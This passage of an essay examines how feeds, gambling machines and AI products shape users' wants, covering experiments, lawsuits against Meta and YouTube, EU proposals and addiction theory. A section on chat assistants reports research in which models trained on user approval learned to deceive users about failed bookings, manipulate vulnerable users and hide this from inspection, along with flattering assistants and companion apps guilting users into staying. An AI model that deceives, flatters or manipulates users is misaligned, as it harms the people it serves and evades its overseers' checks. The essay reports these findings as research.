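Among people who started with the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm ended up with more conservative views than those who stayed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. About 25 percent of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed. On an index of all the policy and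 news questions, the difference was small, at 0.12 standard deviations. Their party loyalties and their feelings about the two parties did not change detectably.

Switching the algorithm off had no such effect. The estimate was precise enough to exclude a reversal of similar size, so the asymmetry is probably real. Gauthier and colleagues trace it partly to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer than half as many by news organisations. People who switched it on were more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end of the study, their chronological feeds would have contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off therefore still sees posts from accounts it led them to follow.

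This helps to explain why Meta's experiments found no effect, since they only switched the algorithm off. The explanation is incomplete, because people who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The effects seemed to occur mainly among Republicans and independents, and may be specific to X in 2023.

Another experiment on X showed that ranking can affect how people feel about their political opponents. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and others reported reordering the feeds of 1,256 users for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Showing people fewer posts hostile to opponents or to democratic norms made them about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and showing them more made them about two points colder. The experiment tested the researchers' reordering, not X's own ranking.

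None of these experiments was designed to detect a change in values. The X study's measure of policy priorities comes closest, because people ranked what mattered to them. But someone can rank crime higher after reading more about it without caring any more about safety. Seven weeks is also a short time to acquire new values, and no experiment has kept people on randomly assigned feeds for the years it might take.

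### When the system changes its picture of the user

A recommender can have a lasting effect on people's behaviour without changing what they want. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment on one of China's largest short-video apps. In 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week, the app ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost stopped for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

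The boost raised late-night use by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent. Eight weeks after it ended, late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher. Over those eight weeks, the share of recommendations that were videos about games was about 4 percent larger than in the comparison group, and the share that were videos about books was 2.4 percent smaller.

Luo and colleagues think the app had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos because it had rarely shown them any. In their account, when these users watched a reminder, the system raised its estimate of their interest and showed them more entertainment of related kinds. Two findings support this. The categories that gained most were those that celebrity fans already tended to see, and live-stream viewing, which is outside the video ranking, didn't change.

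If they are right, the users already had these tastes and only the system's estimate of them changed. The evidence doesn't rule out some change in the users, who also became more likely to watch whatever the app recommended. Another reason for caution is that only 18 percent of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the others. If the reminders account for the whole effect, a single clip of less than thirty seconds nearly doubled late-night use among people who saw it because of the boost, which would be remarkable. The data also cover only behaviour, so they don't show whether users were glad to be awake.

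### When a score replaces an aim

What happened to the photographer could have happened without reinforcement learning. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it value capture, and analysed it at length in a 2024 article. It occurs when someone with rich and subtle values enters a social setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number, and the simplified version comes to dominate their decisions. Nguyen's examples include people who buy a step counter for their health and end up chasing steps, and people who join Twitter to talk to others and end up chasing likes and retweets.

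A score is clearer than a rich aim. It is hard to know whether a photograph has caught the winter light, but anyone can see that it has 212 likes and yesterday's had 90. Nguyen compares this with games, in which people enjoy caring about points for an hour because points are so much clearer than the aims of ordinary life. A chess player stops wanting to capture bishops when the game ends, but a platform's scoring continues indefinitely and concerns something the person already cared about.

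The number of likes also doesn't show who liked a picture or how carefully they looked at it. A like from a stranger who glanced at it for a second counts the same as one from a teacher who studied it. Someone who adopts likes as an aim gives up the chance to adjust that aim to their own life, because the platform has fixed what counts for everyone. Nguyen accepts that simple measures can be useful, for instance to people who need a push to exercise, but objects to what people lose when a measure replaces their own aims.

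Unlike Mollie with her gambling, the photographer feels no conflict about her likes. She would pass Frankfurt's test of endorsement, so it is more useful to ask whether she would reject the process if she saw it. She might be dismayed to learn that she gave up winter landscapes because they look dull on a small screen. Or she might not mind, and say that she always wanted an audience, in which case it would be hard to argue that the app had corrupted her.

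There is evidence for parts of this account. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* argues that people want recognition and therefore repeat the behaviour that algorithms reward. In a 2021 study of 7,331 Twitter users by William Brady and others, people who had received more likes and shares for expressing outrage tended to express more of it later. This shows that users learn from likes and shares, but people can learn to write what an audience likes without changing their values.

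Experiments by the marketing researcher Jordan Etkin, published in 2016, come closer to showing one aim displace another. When Etkin measured how much people coloured, walked or read, they generally did more of it but enjoyed it less, and they were less inclined to continue once the measuring stopped. Measurement seems to have displaced some of the pleasure that had been a reason to do the activity. However, the experiments were brief, and the effect they found is much smaller than a change in how someone lives.

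A better test would be to ask new users why they post, hide the scores from a random half of them, and ask again a year later. Instagram's trial of hidden like counts had the right kind of comparison, but the company's public summary covered how people felt and how they used the app, not their aims. Value capture persuasively describes cases that many people recognise, but nobody yet knows how common it is.

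### Chat assistants trained on approval

Companies train chat assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers. The reward is approval instead of watch time, but the incentive is similar, because an assistant can earn approval by manipulating people as well as by helping them.

Marcus Williams and others showed in 2024 that training language models on user feedback can teach them to manipulate users. They trained fairly small models on feedback from users simulated by another language model. Some of the trained assistants claimed to have made bookings that had failed, and others encouraged users in harmful habits. One urged a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through a week of work. When only 2 percent of the simulated users responded well to such behaviour, the assistant learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. A company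 that inspected average conversations could easily miss this. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad examples, helped in some cases but made the manipulation subtler in others.

The researchers gave the simulated users their vulnerabilities, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce but not how often it does. A milder form of the behavior soon appeared in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after users complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signals that had limited flattery.

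Flattery can affect how people judge their own conduct. Myra Cheng and others (2025) found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving or hurting someone. They then ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with an assistant. People who received flattering answers became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers more highly and were more willing to use the assistant again, so training on their approval would have made the problem worse. The researchers measured intentions soon after the conversation, and those intentions may not last.

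Companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, have more to gain from users' attachment. Julian De Freitas and others (2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes from users of six popular companion apps. In more than a third, the companion's reply pressed the user to stay, for example by sounding hurt or hinting at something the user would miss. In experiments, such replies made people send up to 14 times as many further messages, mostly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. This looks like engineered compulsion on a small scale. It isn't clear that training on approval caused it, because a developer could have written such behaviour into the app's instructions.

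Longer studies have mixed results. In 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more.

Hannah Rose Kirk and others (2025) ran better-controlled trials with 3,532 people, varying how strongly an AI assistant sought a relationship with its user and following some participants for a month. People found the relationship-seeking versions appealing at first, but less so over time. Yet their attachment and their intention to seek companionship from AI in future both grew, which resembles the split between wanting and liking that Robinson and Berridge describe in addiction. Heavy use brought no clear benefit to their mental or social health. The trials are some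 of the best evidence so far that a conversational product can change what people want, although a month of growing attachment does not amount to a new set of values.

Mrinank Sharma and others (2026) used an AI classifier to search about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for signs that it might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. For values, these signs included Claude telling users what they should care about in a relationship, or passing moral verdicts on a partner, when users seemed to be leaving the judgement to it. The classifier found a severe risk of value distortion in roughly one conversation in 2,100. The study used only transcripts, so it could not show whether users' values changed.

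Users tended to rate conversations with this kind of risk more favourably than other conversations. But they gave lower ratings than average when there were signs that they had adopted the assistant's values or acted on its advice. A company that trained an assistant on users' immediate approval would therefore reward some advice that users later regretted.

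## What the public, courts and regulators have agreed on

Voters, jurors and legislators can't wait for researchers to work out whether feeds change people's values. They often agree on a rule without agreeing on why, like the people in Sunstein's example who all vote to protect an endangered species, but for different reasons. A daily time limit for teenagers might appeal to a doctor who worries about sleep and to a lawyer who thinks the company misled parents, even if neither believes that the app corrupted anyone's values. So the reasons for each decision matter as much as the result.

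### What voters want

In Gallup's 2022 poll on moral issues, 71 percent of Americans called gambling morally acceptable. Disapproval is more common in many other countries. In a Pew Research Center survey of 40 countries published in 2014, a median of 62 percent called gambling morally unacceptable, compared with 24 percent in the United States.

People who accept gambling may still want less of it. In 1999 the Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government, reported that about 70 percent of Australians thought gambling did more harm than good and 92 percent didn't want any more poker machines, although most Australians gambled. Surveys by Britain's Gambling Commission in the late 2010s found that about four in five adults thought there were too many opportunities to gamble, yet most agreed that people should have the right to gamble whenever they want.

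Americans have become warier of sports betting since it spread to their phones. In 2025 Pew found that 43 percent thought legal sports betting was bad for society, up from 34 percent in 2022, with little difference between the parties. Among men under 30, the share rose from 22 to 47 percent. But half of all adults still said it was neither good nor bad.

Majorities are larger and more consistent on questions about children and social media. The American figures below come from Pew, the 30-country average from Ipsos, and the Australian and British figures from YouGov.

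| Proposal | Where and when | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Require a parent's consent before a minor opens an account | United States, 2023 | 81% |
| Limit how long minors can spend on social media | United States, 2023 | 69% |
| Keep children under 14 off social media | Average of 30 countries, 2025 | 71% |
| Keep children under 16 off social media | Australia, 2024 | 77% |
| Keep children under 16 off social media | Britain, 2025 | 74% |
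| Regulate big technology companies more | United States, 2024 | 51% |
| Ban TikTok for everyone | United States, 2025 | 34% |

Republicans and Democrats supported the American proposals for minors at similar rates. They differed more on regulating the companies in general, which 60 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans wanted. American teenagers were less supportive of the proposals than adults were, with 46 percent supporting the rule on parental consent and 34 percent supporting time limits.

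Pollsters rarely ask whether the law should limit how much adults use social media. The question about banning TikTok is a poor substitute, because most supporters of a ban were worried about data security and Chinese ownership rather than compulsion. The students who would have paid to switch off TikTok for their whole campus are somewhat better evidence that some adults want a collective limit. The questions about children are also easy to say yes to, since pollsters seldom mention drawbacks such as having to prove one's age.

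### What the Los Angeles jury decided

Kaley G.M., called K.G.M. in court papers, started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. While still a minor, she sued the companies behind YouTube, Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat, saying that the apps' design had addicted her and worsened her mental health. The companies behind TikTok and Snapchat settled days before the trial. On 25 March 2026, when she was 20, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube liable.

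The jurors answered yes to all seven questions in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta, and to the same seven for YouTube. The questions come down to these findings about each company:

- It was negligent in designing or operating its service, and this was a substantial factor in harming her.
- It knew, or should have known, that the service was likely to be dangerous to minors and that users wouldn't realise this.
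- It failed to give an adequate warning, as a reasonable company would have done, and this was also a substantial factor in harming her.

None of the questions mentions values, or even addiction. The verdict is about the health of someone who was a child at the time, and about a danger users couldn't easily see.

According to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026), the jury split 10 to 2 on negligence and harm, and 9 to 3 on damages. A civil verdict in California needs nine votes out of twelve, so one more dissenter would have blocked the award. The jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 percent of each. MLex reports that the jurors found the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud", which allowed them to award punitive damages. Any one of the three is enough,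 so the finding doesn't establish that the companies deceived anyone.

The defence argued that Kaley's troubles began at home. It pointed to abuse by her mother, her father's departure when she was 3, and medical records in which social media played a small part and addiction was never diagnosed. The jury could have accepted some of this and still reached its verdict, because a substantial factor need not be the main one. Kaley testified that cyberbullying made her feel bad but that being away from social media made her feel worse, so she kept scrolling. This part of the case most resembles an override of her values, but the jury didn't have to decide whether it was one.

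Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to set the verdict aside or grant a new trial on 9 June. *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), from the plaintiff's lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center, quotes her as finding substantial evidence that Meta showed a "willful and conscious disregard for the rights and safety of its minor users". To deny such a motion, a judge need only find that the evidence could support the verdict, even if she would have decided differently. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July and Google said YouTube would appeal too, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

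### A $17 billion settlement

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law and ordered it to pay $375 million. The case concerned both addictive design and the sexual exploitation of children on Meta's platforms. A consumer protection violation is closer to deception than negligence is.

Twenty-nine other states accused Meta of deception more directly. They sued in federal court in 2023, claiming that Meta deliberately built features that addict children, hid this from the public, and collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Meta settled in August 2026, about a week into the trial in Oakland. The deal covers claims by 47 states, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Novak Jones (2026) gives the exact sum as $16.68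 billion in *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children*.

Meta also agreed to change how Facebook and Instagram work for children. Under the proposed terms, it will:

- put a "hard cap" on their daily time and add pauses;
- stop push notifications during school hours on weekdays;
- limit like counts and other features that invite comparison;
- check users' ages more reliably and give parents better controls.

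The cap is the most significant change, because a child can't dismiss it. TikTok's optional tool, by comparison, barely reduced teenagers' use.

Virginia's attorney general said that Meta had "intentionally deceived the public", but the settlement ended the trial before a jury could decide whether it had. Meta had strong reasons to settle whether or not it thought it would lose. It had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought that very unlikely, and $17 billion is about one month of its 2025 revenue. Meta could also accept limits for children more easily than limits for everyone, since most of its users are adults.

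In October, Meta settled another case during trial, with a teenager who blamed Facebook and Instagram for harming her mental health (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). Thousands of similar claims remain against Meta and other companies. Each settlement helps a plaintiff, but it also means one fewer jury decides what effects the platforms' designs have.

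### Whether these cases punish speech

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post, and the First Amendment protects a publisher's choices about what to print and how to arrange it. Meta and Google argued that both protected them. The plaintiffs' lawyers had chosen to sue over features such as infinite scroll and autoplay rather than over posts and videos.

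Mike Masnick, who has criticised Meta for years, thinks a site's design can't be separated from its content. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), he asks readers to imagine an Instagram on which every video shows paint drying. He argues that nobody would become addicted to it, even with infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, so the harm must come from the content. In his view, a lawsuit over how a site presents content is therefore a lawsuit over editing. The law professor Eric Goldman, whom Masnick quotes, says the line between design and publishing decisions "seems illusory to me".

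Kuhl had answered a version of this argument before the trial, in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025). She wrote that infinite scroll can be a cause of harm even if it harms someone by leading them to harmful content. Section 230 doesn't protect a company merely because the injury required someone else's post. Meta could still tell the jury that content caused Kaley's injuries. After the trial, Kuhl found substantial evidence that Meta's design had harmed Kaley "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reports.

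The paint example shows that design needs content to have an effect, but it doesn't show that design adds nothing. A builder who leaves the rail off a staircase is responsible when someone falls, even though nobody would have fallen without a reason to go upstairs. The Netflix experiment tested the distinction fairly directly, because turning off autoplay cut viewing while people could still choose from the same programmes.

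Masnick's objection is stronger for recommendations than for autoplay, because a ranking system chooses which posts someone sees, and that is much of what an editor does. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to include and how to display it as protected expression when they follow the platform's own standards. It left open whether the same applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave. X's feed comes close to this because its formula mostly adds up predictions of what a user will do, though X also filters posts by its own rules.

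In September 2025 a federal appeals court let California enforce most of a law restricting personalised feeds for minors, but blocked a rule about hiding like counts because the rule restricted speech. Meta later promised to limit those counts, which avoided the speech problem because companies can voluntarily agree to limits that a legislature may not be allowed to impose.

It is also uncertain whether jurors can separate design from content in practice. Reuters' *Google and Meta denied new US trial* reports that the court repeatedly told them not to consider content. But Kaley had said that social media made her feel insecure, which is hard to explain without considering what she saw.

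Masnick also worries that the same theory will be used against small websites, since every forum has to put its posts in some order. A forum that lists the newest posts first would probably win a negligence case, because few people would call that order dangerous, but the legal costs might still ruin it. One of the main benefits of Section 230 is that it lets a website end a case early, whereas Kuhl ruled that a jury had to decide what harmed Kaley. A hobbyist who runs a forum can't afford an eight-week trial the way Meta can.

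### The European case against TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the serious risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had neither properly assessed the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its personalised recommendations nor taken reasonable steps to reduce them. The Act doesn't ban any of these features.

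The Commission's reasons concern health and loss of control. It thinks a constant supply of new videos puts users into "autopilot mode" and can weaken their self-control. It says TikTok disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. The finding covers harm to users in general, including minors and vulnerable adults.

The Commission wants TikTok to change the app's basic design, for instance by turning off infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender. This demands much more than another reminder. But the finding isn't a final decision, and TikTok has a chance to respond. In late September, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) still described it as preliminary.

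In April the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta was doing too little to keep children under 13 off Instagram and Facebook. In July the EU demanded a "youth mode" for social media, according to AFP's *EU demands ‘youth mode’ to protect children from addictive social media features* (2026).

### A ban for children and a switch for adults

In autumn 2026 the European Commission proposed two laws that directly address addictive design: the KIDS Act, which protects people under 18, and the Digital Fairness Act, which covers consumers of all ages. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes them as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

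The KIDS Act says social media and video platforms must not be designed or run in ways that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. The Digital Fairness Act has a similar test, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, describes as covering features "designed, or reasonably foreseen" to encourage compulsive use. Under either test, a company couldn't defend itself by saying it never meant to hook anyone, and a regulator wouldn't have to prove that any user was clinically addicted. But someone will have to decide how much use is excessive, and neither test refers to what users would choose on reflection.

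The proposals treat the same features very differently depending on who is using them:

| Feature | Under 18 | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Endless feeds and autoplay without real breaks | Banned on social media and video platforms | On, but users can switch them off |
| Streaks and rewards for coming back | Banned on social media and video platforms | On, but users can switch them off |
| Feeds based on profiling | Banned | Allowed; existing law makes very large platforms offer an alternative |
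| Notifications | None at night, and none designed to pull users back | Fake ones banned |
| Paid loot boxes (random prizes in games) | Banned | Allowed if the odds are shown; players can disable them |
| Paid in-game currencies | Off unless a parent approves | Allowed if the real price is shown |
| False claims that stock is low | Banned | Banned |

The KIDS Act would also bar children under 13 from having their own social media accounts. Those aged 13 and 14 could have only a "mini account", managed by a parent and limited to one hour a day. From 15, teenagers could open accounts themselves. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*, adds that platforms would have to show that their services are safe for minors, whereas regulators currently have to show that the services are unsafe.

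In May, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen justified new rules by listing risks such as sleep deprivation, depression and self-harm, and she blamed "business models that treat our children’s attention as a commodity" (Malay Mail, 2026). Her case is mostly about health, but the remark about attention is closer to a moral complaint, because it would apply even to a child who slept well.

The rules for children could affect many adults. According to Galissaire, the design rules apply unless the provider has established that the user is over 18. An adult who refuses to prove her age might therefore get the version without endless scrolling. Even if she liked that version, she would have had to choose between her privacy and the ordinary product. LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* reports that consumer advocates and industry lobbyists both raise privacy concerns about age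 checks. Australia's regulator has found that teenagers get around that country's ban fairly easily.

The Digital Fairness Act's treatment of adults is more contested. The Commission considered turning attention-maximising features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt businesses and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, criticises this choice on behalf of the campaign group European Digital Rights. She expects the off switches to fare like cookie banners, which companies made so irritating that people blamed the law. She also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58 percent of the people who supported action on addictive design wanted these features off until the user turned them on. People who answer a consultation are rarely typical of the public, and this figure leaves out those who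 opposed any action.

Her worry about defaults has better evidence behind it, since few of Meta's users hid like counts themselves but many left them hidden when that was the default. An off switch will mostly help people who already know they want it. But some people in the Netflix experiment liked autoplay, and a switch lets them keep it.

The Digital Fairness Act would still change how the law treats time. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that it counts a decision to keep using a service as a "transactional decision", like a decision to buy something. A company could then break consumer law by manipulating someone into staying, even if that person paid nothing. The Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, including the value of lost time.

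It also recognises that circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. But the misfortune or circumstance must be "of such gravity as to impair the consumer’s judgment", as quoted in EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A recent bereavement might qualify, but a nurse's tiredness at one in the morning probably wouldn't, even though it may be why she is still watching.

Both laws are only proposals. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree on the final texts, and either could move a feature from one column of the table to the other.

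### What AI developers say about engagement

Some AI companies have published rules that go further than these laws. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which it uses to train its Claude models, says that technology can easily serve people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones. It tells Claude not to flatter users or try to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we go back to because they add something to our lives, not because we feel compelled to.

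Under the constitution, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can just write it. If the person has said they want to improve their skills, Claude should take that into account. The endorsement test is close to Frankfurt's, and it applies to adults as well as children.

OpenAI has made similar promises. In August 2025 it said that it cared less about how long people spent in ChatGPT than about whether they did what they came to do, and it added reminders to take a break during long sessions. In January 2026, when it announced plans for advertising, it repeated that it didn't optimise for time spent. That promise matters more once a company sells advertisements, because longer use lets it show more of them. In February 2026 Anthropic cited this incentive as a reason to keep Claude free of advertising.

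Not every company has accepted such rules. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released an animated companion called Ani that kept a score of its affection for the user and unlocked more intimate behaviour as the score rose. Published principles also show only what a company says it wants. GPT-4o, for example, flattered people even though OpenAI hadn't set out to make it do so. To check the promises, an outsider would need to know which measures companies use to decide whether to release a new version, and companies seldom publish those.

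### Children, concealment and loss of control

Most of these decisions involve children, a hidden danger and some loss of control, so it helps to consider cases where one of the three is missing.

Hardly anyone disputes that deception is enough reason by itself to restrict a practice. The Digital Fairness Act would ban a false claim that only two rooms are left, even if the customer is a calm adult who doesn't habitually book hotels. Gambling law has also restricted deception for decades. Nevada's regulators objected to one way of manufacturing near misses in 1989, and Britain now bars online slots from celebrating a loss as if it were a win.

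When the users are children, nobody has to show that a product conceals anything. The KIDS Act would forbid an endless feed for a fourteen-year-old even if it carried a prominent warning. People who disagree about adult freedom can accept this because a child's considered preferences are still forming, and most people already let parents and the law overrule children on things like alcohol. Children are also easier to restrict because they can't vote. The American teenagers in Pew's survey were much less enthusiastic about restrictions than their parents' generation.

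Agreement is weakest about adults who know what a product does to them and still can't stop. For feeds, the Commission offers these adults a switch, and the Los Angeles jury's finding of danger concerned minors, so an adult plaintiff would have to prove something different. Gambling is the main exception, since Britain's stake limits apply even to customers who understand the odds, and Norway removed its machines for everyone. One purpose of Britain's Gambling Act of 2005 is to protect "children and other vulnerable persons", so the law can cover adults without treating them all as incompetent. Gambling losses are also easy to count, and doctors recognise gambling disorder but still disagree about social media addiction.

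No court or regulator has ruled on a case like that of the photographer who came to care mainly about likes. She is an adult with no injury to show a jury, and because she is happy with the app, she has no reason to look for an off switch.

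## The case that these products serve their users, and where agreement ends

Defenders of these products would say that the photographer needs no protection from an app she is happy with. They can say the same of many other users, and some economists would extend the defence to people whose habits are expensive and harmful.

### Addiction as a plan

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) argue that even strong addictions are usually rational, meaning that addicts look ahead and follow a consistent plan to make their lives go as well as possible by their own standards. They apply the theory to gambling, music, religion and work as well as drugs. Practising the piano makes the next hour of playing more rewarding, so a beginner who foresees this may sensibly put up with scales.

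In their model, a person's well-being at any moment depends on current use of the product (c), spending on everything else, and a stock of past use that still affects the person (S). Use adds to the stock, and a fraction δ of it fades in each period:

Change in S = c − δS

A larger stock of past consumption lowers the person's well-being or earnings if the habit is harmful and raises them if it is beneficial. The person takes this into account, so the full price of an hour at a slot machine is the money it costs plus the later harm, and the full price of an hour of piano practice is the money it costs minus the later benefit.

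Becker and Murphy call a product potentially addictive for someone if using more of it now leads that person to use more later. In the simplest version of the model, this happens when:

(σ + 2δ) × m > h

Here m is how much a larger stock increases the appeal of further use, h is how quickly the harm from each addition to the stock mounts up, and σ is how heavily the person discounts the future. Impatient people are therefore more prone to harmful addictions, and the same product can be addictive for one person but not another.

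Strong addictions have a tipping point. Suppose half of a gambler's stock of past play, S, fades each week, and her best plan each week is to play for 0.7S − 2 hours. If her stock is 10, she plays for five hours, which exactly replaces what fades. If it is 12, she plays for 6.4 hours, her stock rises to 12.4, and the habit keeps growing. If it is 8, she plays for 3.6 hours, her stock falls to 7.6, and she eventually stops. A divorce that affected her as much as four hours of past play could move her from 8 to 12, and the habit could then continue after her distress had passed.

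This helps Becker and Murphy answer the objection that real addicts are miserable. They say that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and that they would be "even more unhappy if they were prevented from consuming the addictive goods".

There is some evidence that addicts look ahead. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person had fallen by 34 percent eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, although the diseases it warned of were often decades away. But in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (1990), Chaloupka found that younger and less educated smokers behaved much more short-sightedly than others. If the same is true of social media users, the theory of rational addiction fits teenagers worst.

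The theory has most trouble explaining people who want to stop. Becker and Murphy compare a smoker who wants to quit but can't with a single person who wants to marry but can't. They say both will act when they find a way to make the long-term benefits outweigh the short-term drawbacks. That can explain why people try one method after another, but not why they would pay to restrict themselves, because someone with a consistent plan gains nothing from losing an option. More than half of the participants in the phone experiment gave up money to keep their time limits.

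Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, assume instead that addicts' use is often a mistake, that experience sensitises them to cues that trigger these mistakes, and that they know this and try to manage it. In the model, a person normally chooses in a "cold" state, but a cue can switch them into a "hot" state in which they use the product even if they would prefer not to. Past use makes the switch more likely.

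Suppose a gambler walks home past a bar with slot machines, and each evening there is a 30 percent chance that seeing them leads her to play. Over five evenings, she has an 83 percent chance of playing at least once. If she takes a longer route that cuts the nightly chance to 5 percent, the five-evening chance falls to 23 percent. On this account, her choice to take the longer route is better evidence of what she wants than an evening she spends playing.

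This reply lets critics call any choice they dislike a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel's account is most convincing when the person's own precautions support it. Their model also leaves out many people who stop without treatment, a gap that *Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* tries to fill. Cues may also matter less for phones than for drugs, since people who turned off notifications for a week didn't use their phones less.

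Barberis (2016) shows how a gambler's plan can fail even without cues. People tend to give too much weight to a small chance of a large win, which can make a casino attractive to someone who plans to leave after modest losses and continue only while winning. Once she is losing, she would rather stay and try to win the money back. What she does depends on whether she foresaw this and, if so, whether she could commit herself in advance, for example by leaving her bank card at home. A machine that gives her a good evening under those conditions may give a terrible one to a friend who was sure she could stop.

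Rational addiction may describe some users well, but a company can't assume it describes all of them just because they keep coming back.

### Relief that a player endorses

Mollie disowned her habit, but other players may not. A widower might play video slots four evenings a week without expecting to win, lose no more than his pension allows, and say that these are the only hours when he doesn't miss his wife. Removing the machines wouldn't end his grief. Anyone who thinks the machines have corrupted him has to explain why we should discount his own view of those evenings.

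One possible reason is that the machines helped to form that opinion. In *Sour grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If all that matters is satisfying wants, keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm, because he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. If people's wants adapted without limit, Elster argues, whatever we did would satisfy them, so we couldn't use their satisfaction to decide what to do.

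Elster had in mind an unconscious reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach, according to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. Something similar could happen to a heavy gambler. Suppose he ignores his friends' calls while he plays, the friends stop calling, and he decides that they were never much company. He would then be content with the machines partly because he had lost his friends by playing them.

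People often adapt sensibly to what they can't have. A runner with a ruined knee, for example, may come to love swimming. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are fully rational, and that the way to tell the good ones from the bad is by how the person appraises them. The runner's love of swimming would pass that test, but a product that shapes what people want might also shape how they appraise those wants.

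Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, uses an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman to show why approving of a desire isn't enough to make it one's own. A woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and wishes she had no such disobedient desires. Her reluctance may be more her own than her disapproval of it.

Colburn therefore adds that, to decide for themselves what is valuable, people must not only be disposed to endorse it on reflection but also reflect independently. Their reflection isn't independent if a preference has a covert explanation, which is one that would no longer explain the preference if the person knew about it. For example, a cinema might flash advertisements for ice cream too briefly for the audience to notice. People who then want ice cream will think they want it for its taste. If they find out about the advertisements,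 they will either reject the desire or find some other reason to keep it.

Losses disguised as wins come close to failing this test. Someone who likes a game because it "pays all the time" could hardly keep liking it for that reason after learning that most of the payouts were losses. The widower, by contrast, knows exactly why he plays, and knowing it doesn't spoil his relief. Mollie could also explain her habit, but she didn't endorse it.

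Colburn leaves open whether the absence of covert influence is enough for independence, so it remains unclear whether the widower's preference for playing is independent. If he still preferred to play after a month away from the machines, with some company and perhaps some help with his grief, it would be presumptuous to overrule him. Nobody has established how many players are like him, since the studies of dark flow didn't measure this.

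### What ordinary users would lose

Most people who gamble don't have a gambling problem, and their losses can be a fair price for an evening out. The psychiatrist George Ainslie compares a night at the casino to a suspense film, because many small wins and losses build towards a total that the player learns only at the end.

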